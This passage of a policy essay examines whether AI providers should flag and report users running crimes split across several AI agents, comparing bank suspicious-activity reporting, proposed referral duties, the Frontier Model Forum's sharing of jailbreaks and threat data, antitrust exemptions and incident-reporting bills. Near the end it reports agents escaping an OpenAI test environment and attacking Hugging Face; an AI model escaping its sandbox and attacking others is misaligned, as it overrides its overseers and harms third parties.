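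But a flag is more like a bank's alert than a SAR, because a person can dismiss it before anyone outside the company hears of it. The 19 large banks in the 2018 survey had about 16 million alerts and more than 14,000 compliance staff. At that ratio of alerts to staff, the provider would need about 55,000 people. That estimate is surely too high, because the bank staff had other duties and a reviewer can quickly recognise a crime novel. If the average flag took five minutes, about 2,900 full-time reviewers could check them all.

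The reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack in a given week, and the software flags all of them. Only about one flag in a thousand is then correct. If the reviewers passed on one in every thousand false flags, they would report about 1,200 innocent people to the police each week, as many as there were real attackers. OpenAI actually makes about 15 referrals a week, so either its reviewers reject nearly every flag or its software flags far fewer people than in this example.

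A rule against invoice fraud would do worse, because the behaviour it has to flag is much more common. If one user in a hundred formed a company and billed for its first jobs in a given year, flagging this pattern would pick out 12 million people, nearly all of them honest.

Better software helps detect some kinds of crime. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early internal tests it cut the number of images people had to review by 48 percent while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. A similar improvement would reduce the 62 million flags to about 32 million. But an abusive image is itself the crime, so a good enough classifier can recognise it. An invoice for a repair that never happened can be identical to one for a real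 repair, and in that case no amount of training on invoices would help a classifier tell them apart.

### The argument over mandatory referrals

Neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving their customers' communications to the government. As Van Dort explains, the Act allows but doesn't require disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

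De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, sees two precedents for requiring more. The Bank Secrecy Act makes banks keep records as well as report. The federal law on child sexual abuse material requires an online service that finds such material to report it to a national clearinghouse, which passes the report to the police. A large service that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000. But the law doesn't require services to search for the material. Appeals courts have upheld it partly for that reason, and one wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Requiring AI companies to search conversations would bring back the constitutional dispute over bank records.

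A company with no duty to search can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto notes that providers could move their models onto users' own devices, or adopt encryption that lets a model work on data the provider can't read. Banks have much less room to do this, because regulators expect them to monitor accounts. The danger is greater for split schemes than for threats, because a frightened relative may still report a threat to the police, but nobody can connect ten harmless-looking tasks without logs.

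Supporters of a duty think companies should not make these decisions alone. paNOW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, asked for "a clear and transparent threshold that protects the companies" as well as the public. Van Dort proposes that when providers' algorithms flag content as a serious threat, the providers send it to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. She points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety.

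At the error rate in the example above, though, Van Dort's tipline would receive 1.2 million mistaken flags a week from one company. In Fortune (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposed a narrower approach modeled on a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling. A patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, he killed her, and her family sued. The court held that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior would apply a duty to warn only after an AI system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and would start with the most serious and credible threats.

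That would keep the numbers manageable, but company staff would still have to make the hardest judgement. OpenAI's staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's account and concluded that the threat wasn't imminent. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge.

Diab opposes making AI companies report possible violence to the police. Canadian law already makes doctors report suspected child abuse and banks report suspicious transactions, but he argues that AI companies would have to predict violence from fragments of language, which might come from someone writing a thriller, playing a game or venting. Professional threat assessors also look at a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, which a chatbot company will seldom know. He expects companies to protect themselves by reporting ambiguous conversations, much as banks file defensively,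 and the police to spend their time sorting through those reports. He also thinks people would stop using chatbots to work through difficult emotions if anything they typed could lead to a police report.

As a compromise, Diab considers a triage agency like Canada's financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports and decides what to pass on to the police. He thinks it would reduce over-reporting. But the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and it would work from the same fragments. He prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with each provider, with help from police and mental-health experts.

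Others share parts of this view. Michael Geist (2026), another Canadian law professor, warned that making companies liable for failing to report private conversations creates risks. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". But she told 620 CKRM that a reporting provision should be considered.

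Diab is right about the lack of context, and the Texas teenager is a good example. His preference for voluntary standards is less convincing, because companies already face strong pressure to report. Three sets of plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, none of them for reporting too many people. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits. British Columbia sued in September 2026, seeking the cost of rebuilding a secondary school, according to Developpez.com's *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. The attorneys general of eight US states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

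A company in that position has good reason to refer doubtful cases even if no statute requires it. A law with a narrow threshold, and a safe harbour for companies that apply it honestly, might lead to fewer defensive referrals than the threat of open-ended damages. This is the stronger part of Eby's argument. The jump in OpenAI's referrals doesn't show whether defensive referral has already begun, because the company also changed its criteria and nobody has published how the additional cases turned out.

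### Banks and providers compared

Diab's contrast between banks and AI companies was about violence. For fraud, the differences partly run the other way.

| | Bank | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Must verify who its customers are | May not recognise a banned user who opens another account |
| What it sees | Amounts, dates and the parties to a payment | Questions, documents and sometimes the user's stated purpose |
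| Cost of review | Roughly $150 per alert at large US banks | Trained staff must read conversations in context |
| Law on reporting | Must report suspicions and has protection from customers' lawsuits | US law allows disclosure in an emergency but doesn't require it |
| Risk of staying silent | Fines from regulators | Lawsuits from victims and governments |
| Privacy | Payments can reveal habits and beliefs | Conversations can reveal thoughts directly |

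The provider can read an agent's conversations, which is potentially a great advantage. No bank record would show that the repairs were fictitious, but the manager might tell the invoice agent so. A careful fraudster, however, will type only what an honest contractor would. Reading conversations therefore works best against people who confide in the AI, such as the woman with the diary, and it will also flag many who were joking. A health ethics researcher writing in The Tyee (2026) makes a related point, that users routinely disclose fears and violent fantasies to chatbots because the chats are private, unlike social media posts, and chatbots are designed to respond warmly.

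The provider's main weakness is identifying its users, and it could do more to verify who they are. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already lets adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers confirm their age through an outside verification company. Checking every user's identity would make it much easier to connect one person's tasks across several accounts. However, it would also link users' names to every sensitive question they ask, such as one about an illness or a violent husband. The manager could still avoid detection by borrowing a friend's account.

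The law on disclosure may be the biggest obstacle to referrals about fraud. Suppose one provider ran all three agents and worked out the whole scheme. A bank with equivalent evidence would have to file a SAR. The provider could close his account, but the emergency exception would not let it send his chats to the police, because stealing $90,000 from a manufacturer doesn't put anyone in danger of death or injury. It would need another legal ground. Companies often rely on users' consent to a privacy policy, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether such consent is sufficient.

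An alert from the payment agent to the manufacturer avoids this difficulty. The bills and approvals are the manufacturer's own records, so the manufacturer can take them to the police itself.

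## Sharing warnings between AI companies

Donors to a fake charity, unlike an employer, have no records of their own to check. If one provider's agent wrote the appeals and another provider's agent built the donation page, the two companies would have to share information to connect them. In the banking tests, pooling information helped most when a scheme ran through many accounts at many institutions, so it might help here too. But AI companies mostly can't match customers by name and taxpayer number, as banks can. So far, AI companies have shared much more information about attacks on their models than about crimes by their customers.

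### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The pilot has six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

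- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members may share information about possible attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

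A company may use the information it receives only for the nine purposes set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These are threat detection, safer model development, incident response, model evaluation, better safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and fixing weaknesses in its own systems.

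The invoice fraud fits none of the three categories. The purchasing manager doesn't break into a model or trick it, and drafting a bill is not a dangerous capability. A hacking operation split across agents fits much better. Members could warn each other about attackers like those in the cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

The Forum's published descriptions mention "threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators", but they don't mention members sharing account-level information, such as customers' account records, chat logs or lists of banned users. Some identifying details may still pass between companies, because an indicator could be an internet address that an attacker used.

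In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

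The Forum reported these results itself and gave no count of warnings sent or attacks stopped, so its record is about as hard to judge as the Dutch monitoring company's. The claim about jailbreaks is believable, though, because a company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day, which it can't do with a warning about a person.

### Why the companies worked together against copying

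On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. The opening of its article is in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), and the full text is in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

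In the copying method, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. AI companies do this with their own models, but their terms of service forbid outsiders from using it to build competing ones. The three companies want to detect and block such attempts and identify who is responsible. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the details come mostly from unnamed sources.

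The companies had exchanged jailbreaks by February, before they shared information about copying. But trying to identify the people behind an attack goes further than exchanging prompts, and with copying the companies had a lot of their own money at stake. According to one unnamed source, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI labs billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

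The three companies' financial interest helps solve the free-rider problem that discourages banks from sharing. Each company is a likely target, so each can expect useful warnings in return for its own. If OpenAI warned Google about the purchasing manager, the warning might save the manufacturer $90,000, but neither AI company would gain anything.

Copying a model is also easier to spot, because it takes an unusually large number of requests, whereas the manager needs only ten invoices. The law is also more favorable to sharing warnings about copying. The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosures to other companies as well as to the government, but it makes an exception for those needed to protect the provider's own rights or property, which suits a company whose model someone is copying. That exception would be hard to apply to a theft from a manufacturer.

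### How the agreement compares with section 314(b)

| | Banks under section 314(b) | The Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, of which over 7,200 have registered | Six member companies, with plans to add other frontier developers |
| Legal protection | A safe harbour in federal law | Private legal arrangements between the members |
| Personal data | Customers' names, transactions and device numbers | Possible attackers and technical indicators, with no mention of customer records |
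| Purpose limits | Finding and reporting laundering or terrorist financing, decisions about accounts, and compliance | Nine safety and security uses |
| Secrecy | Banks must protect what they receive and may not reveal a SAR | Members exchange information confidentially and protect intellectual property |
| Route to government | A bank that becomes suspicious must file a SAR | None built in, though the Forum is exploring one |

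Because the Forum is small, an AI company can ask the other five members at once, whereas a bank may not know whom to ask. But a fraudster can avoid its members by choosing a smaller provider.

The biggest difference is legal protection. The banks' safe harbour gives them a defence if a customer sues them for passing on his details. The Forum says it has established "necessary legal protections", but a private agreement gives a company no such defence.

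The permitted uses also differ. The Forum lists nine, and none mentions decisions about particular customers' accounts, although a company might argue that monitoring for misuse includes such decisions.

The US government may provide another way to share warnings. An executive order in 2026 told agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the industry's voluntary help, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The clearinghouse could help against hackers, but it would do little about fraud.

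### Competition law

The Sherman Act forbids competitors, such as AI companies, from making agreements that restrain trade. Sharing information about jailbreaks seems unlikely to violate it. But if several large providers shared a list of banned users and agreed to refuse everyone on it, a rejected customer could claim that the agreement is an illegal boycott.

The federal agencies that enforce antitrust law withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked the public for ideas on a replacement, but hadn't issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, criticised the AI companies' cooperation. Bloomberg's sources said in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared about copying.

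A 2014 policy statement from the antitrust agencies still helps companies share cybersecurity information. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with competitively sensitive facts about prices, costs, output and customers. A warning about a user is information about a customer, so the statement is least reassuring about the kind of sharing that could expose a fraud split across AI agents.

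Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information in good faith about listed AI security risks. The listed risks include theft or copying by certain foreign countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI, but not ordinary fraud.

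The exemption for sharing information would have fairly strict conditions. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove that it acted for security purposes and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served other ends. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The exemption would not permit price-fixing or boycotts.

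The bill would protect companies only from antitrust claims, not from customers' privacy lawsuits, and it has no rules about personal data. It would therefore offer much less than section 314(b), even if Congress added fraud to the list.

The sponsors' main concern was copying. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions distillation in its headline and lists the Forum among the channels the exemption would cover. Of the Forum's six members, only Google is listed as an endorser. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

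Critics suspect that the large companies want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep out smaller competitors. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan.

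Much of this criticism concerns agreements to slow the release of new models, which the bill would also allow if companies notified the Justice Department first. These agreements limit competition far more than warnings about attackers do, and Congress could exempt the warnings without exempting the agreements. A letter from the Justice Department could probably settle most doubts about sharing technical information sooner than a new law.

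Congress has not enacted the exemption. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate hadn't begun debating that bill by early November because a vote to start debate had failed in July. An existing law that protects companies when they share technical information about cyberattacks was due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extended it.

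### One person, several accounts

Even with complete legal protection, providers would often not know they had the same customer. A person can open one account with a work email address and another with a private one. Providers could compare phone numbers, payment cards or internet addresses, using encrypted matching to reveal only the overlaps. But a fraudster can get another phone number cheaply, and everyone in a university hall may share an internet address.

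Matching would therefore mostly link honest people. Suppose a million people use two providers and 100 of them are running a split fraud. If 80 percent of the honest users give both providers the same phone number, but only 20 percent of the fraudsters do, matching links 20 fraudsters and nearly 800,000 honest people.

The customer may also be a business that sells its own service. The manager's invoice agent might come from a small software firm that pays a large provider for the underlying model. The provider then has an account for the firm, which may have thousands of customers, but not for the manager. To find out who sent the request, the provider would have to ask the firm.

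In the invoice fraud, AI companies could link only the registration and invoice agents, even if they matched customers perfectly. The evidence against the manager is in his employer's approval records, so the payment agent's provider would have to search a customer's files to find it.

### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Researchers have proposed ways to make agents easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggested agent identifiers, which would identify an AI agent to the websites and other agents it deals with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and other colleagues, 2025) discussed tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company.

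Applied to the invoice fraud, an identifier could work like this:

1. The provider gives the manager's agent a code and keeps a record of who he is.
2. The agent attaches the code when it registers the company, and the registry stores it.
3. The invoice agent attaches its own code to each bill, and the manufacturer stores that.
4. If an auditor finds that nobody made the repairs, investigators ask the providers who was behind both codes.

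This would make the investigation much faster, but somebody would still have to become suspicious before it could start. Section 314(a) has the same limit, because investigators need a launderer's name before they can use it to find all of his accounts.

The codes would need something in common to reveal a scheme nobody suspected. If every agent that worked for the manager carried the same personal code, the manufacturer could ask the registry whether that code also appeared on the new company's papers. But an honest user's agent would also carry the same code when it booked a clinic appointment, looked for a divorce lawyer and donated to a political party. Anyone who obtained records from two of those places could connect them. Using a new code for every task would prevent this, but then only the user's provider could link the tasks.

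An identifier is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) borrowed customer checks from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power verify their biggest customers, keep records, and report any that are high-risk to the government.

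Egan and Heim's proposal was aimed at people who train frontier models, and it used a threshold for computing power. Three agents that file a form, write ten bills and schedule some payments would fall far below it. To catch the manager, providers would have to check the identity of every ordinary user, which is much more intrusive than what Egan and Heim proposed.

### Models that no provider runs

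A fraudster can avoid AI providers altogether by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Most models from Chinese labs are open-weight, according to Hindustan Times. If the manager runs one himself, no provider has a log of his requests or an account it can close. He can also remove any code that would identify his agent.

Checks by the AI companies would then mainly catch people who use the big commercial services, either for convenience or because they need the best models. Invoice fraud doesn't need the best models, since a modest model can draft a bill for boiler repairs, and the manager could also write it without AI. Losing access to frontier models would hinder a hacker more, which is another reason the Forum's narrow agreement suits cyberattacks better than fraud.

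The institutions that deal with the agents could still run checks. A company registry could refuse filings from agents without an identifier, though the manager could then fill in the form himself. The bank that opens an account for his new company has to verify his identity whether or not he used AI. Banks may therefore be better placed than AI providers to connect the steps of frauds that end in a payment.

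### Reporting an incident and reporting a user

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally tells the authorities about a particular event. It warns that broad reporting duties could produce so many reports that they "obscure genuinely actionable signals". It also expects companies to share less with each other if doing so could trigger a duty to report.

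Banks' experience with suspicious activity reports (SARs) gives some support to the Forum's warning against a broad reporting duty. But the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so a narrow duty would save them work and embarrassment. The Forum also offers no data on how many reports a broad duty would produce. If 50 developers each reported one incident a week, the government would receive 2,600 reports a year, which a small team could read. American institutions file about that many SARs every five hours. The warning is much stronger against a duty to report suspicious users, because a single provider could have millions of false flags.

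Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers. It would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

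A week may be too short to find out what went wrong. The Forum argues that requiring companies to explain the cause under a tight deadline leads to unreliable reports. A sensible rule would require a short first notice and a fuller account later.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The idea seems likely to return. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Moran is to co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety. They also cite Politico's report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was expanding the incident-reporting rules in a separate AI bill.

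Such a law would not require developers to report users like the purchasing manager. An incident report describes what a model or its developer did and often doesn't need to name a customer. For example, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could report the incident without accusing any user of a crime. A referral accuses a particular person, so a mistaken referral can do far more harm than a mistaken incident report.

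In the invoice fraud, there might be no incident to report, because all three agents did what their users asked. The two kinds of report overlap when someone uses a model to attack a computer network. The developer could then tell the government how the attacker got past its safeguards, and decide separately whether to give the police the attacker's name.
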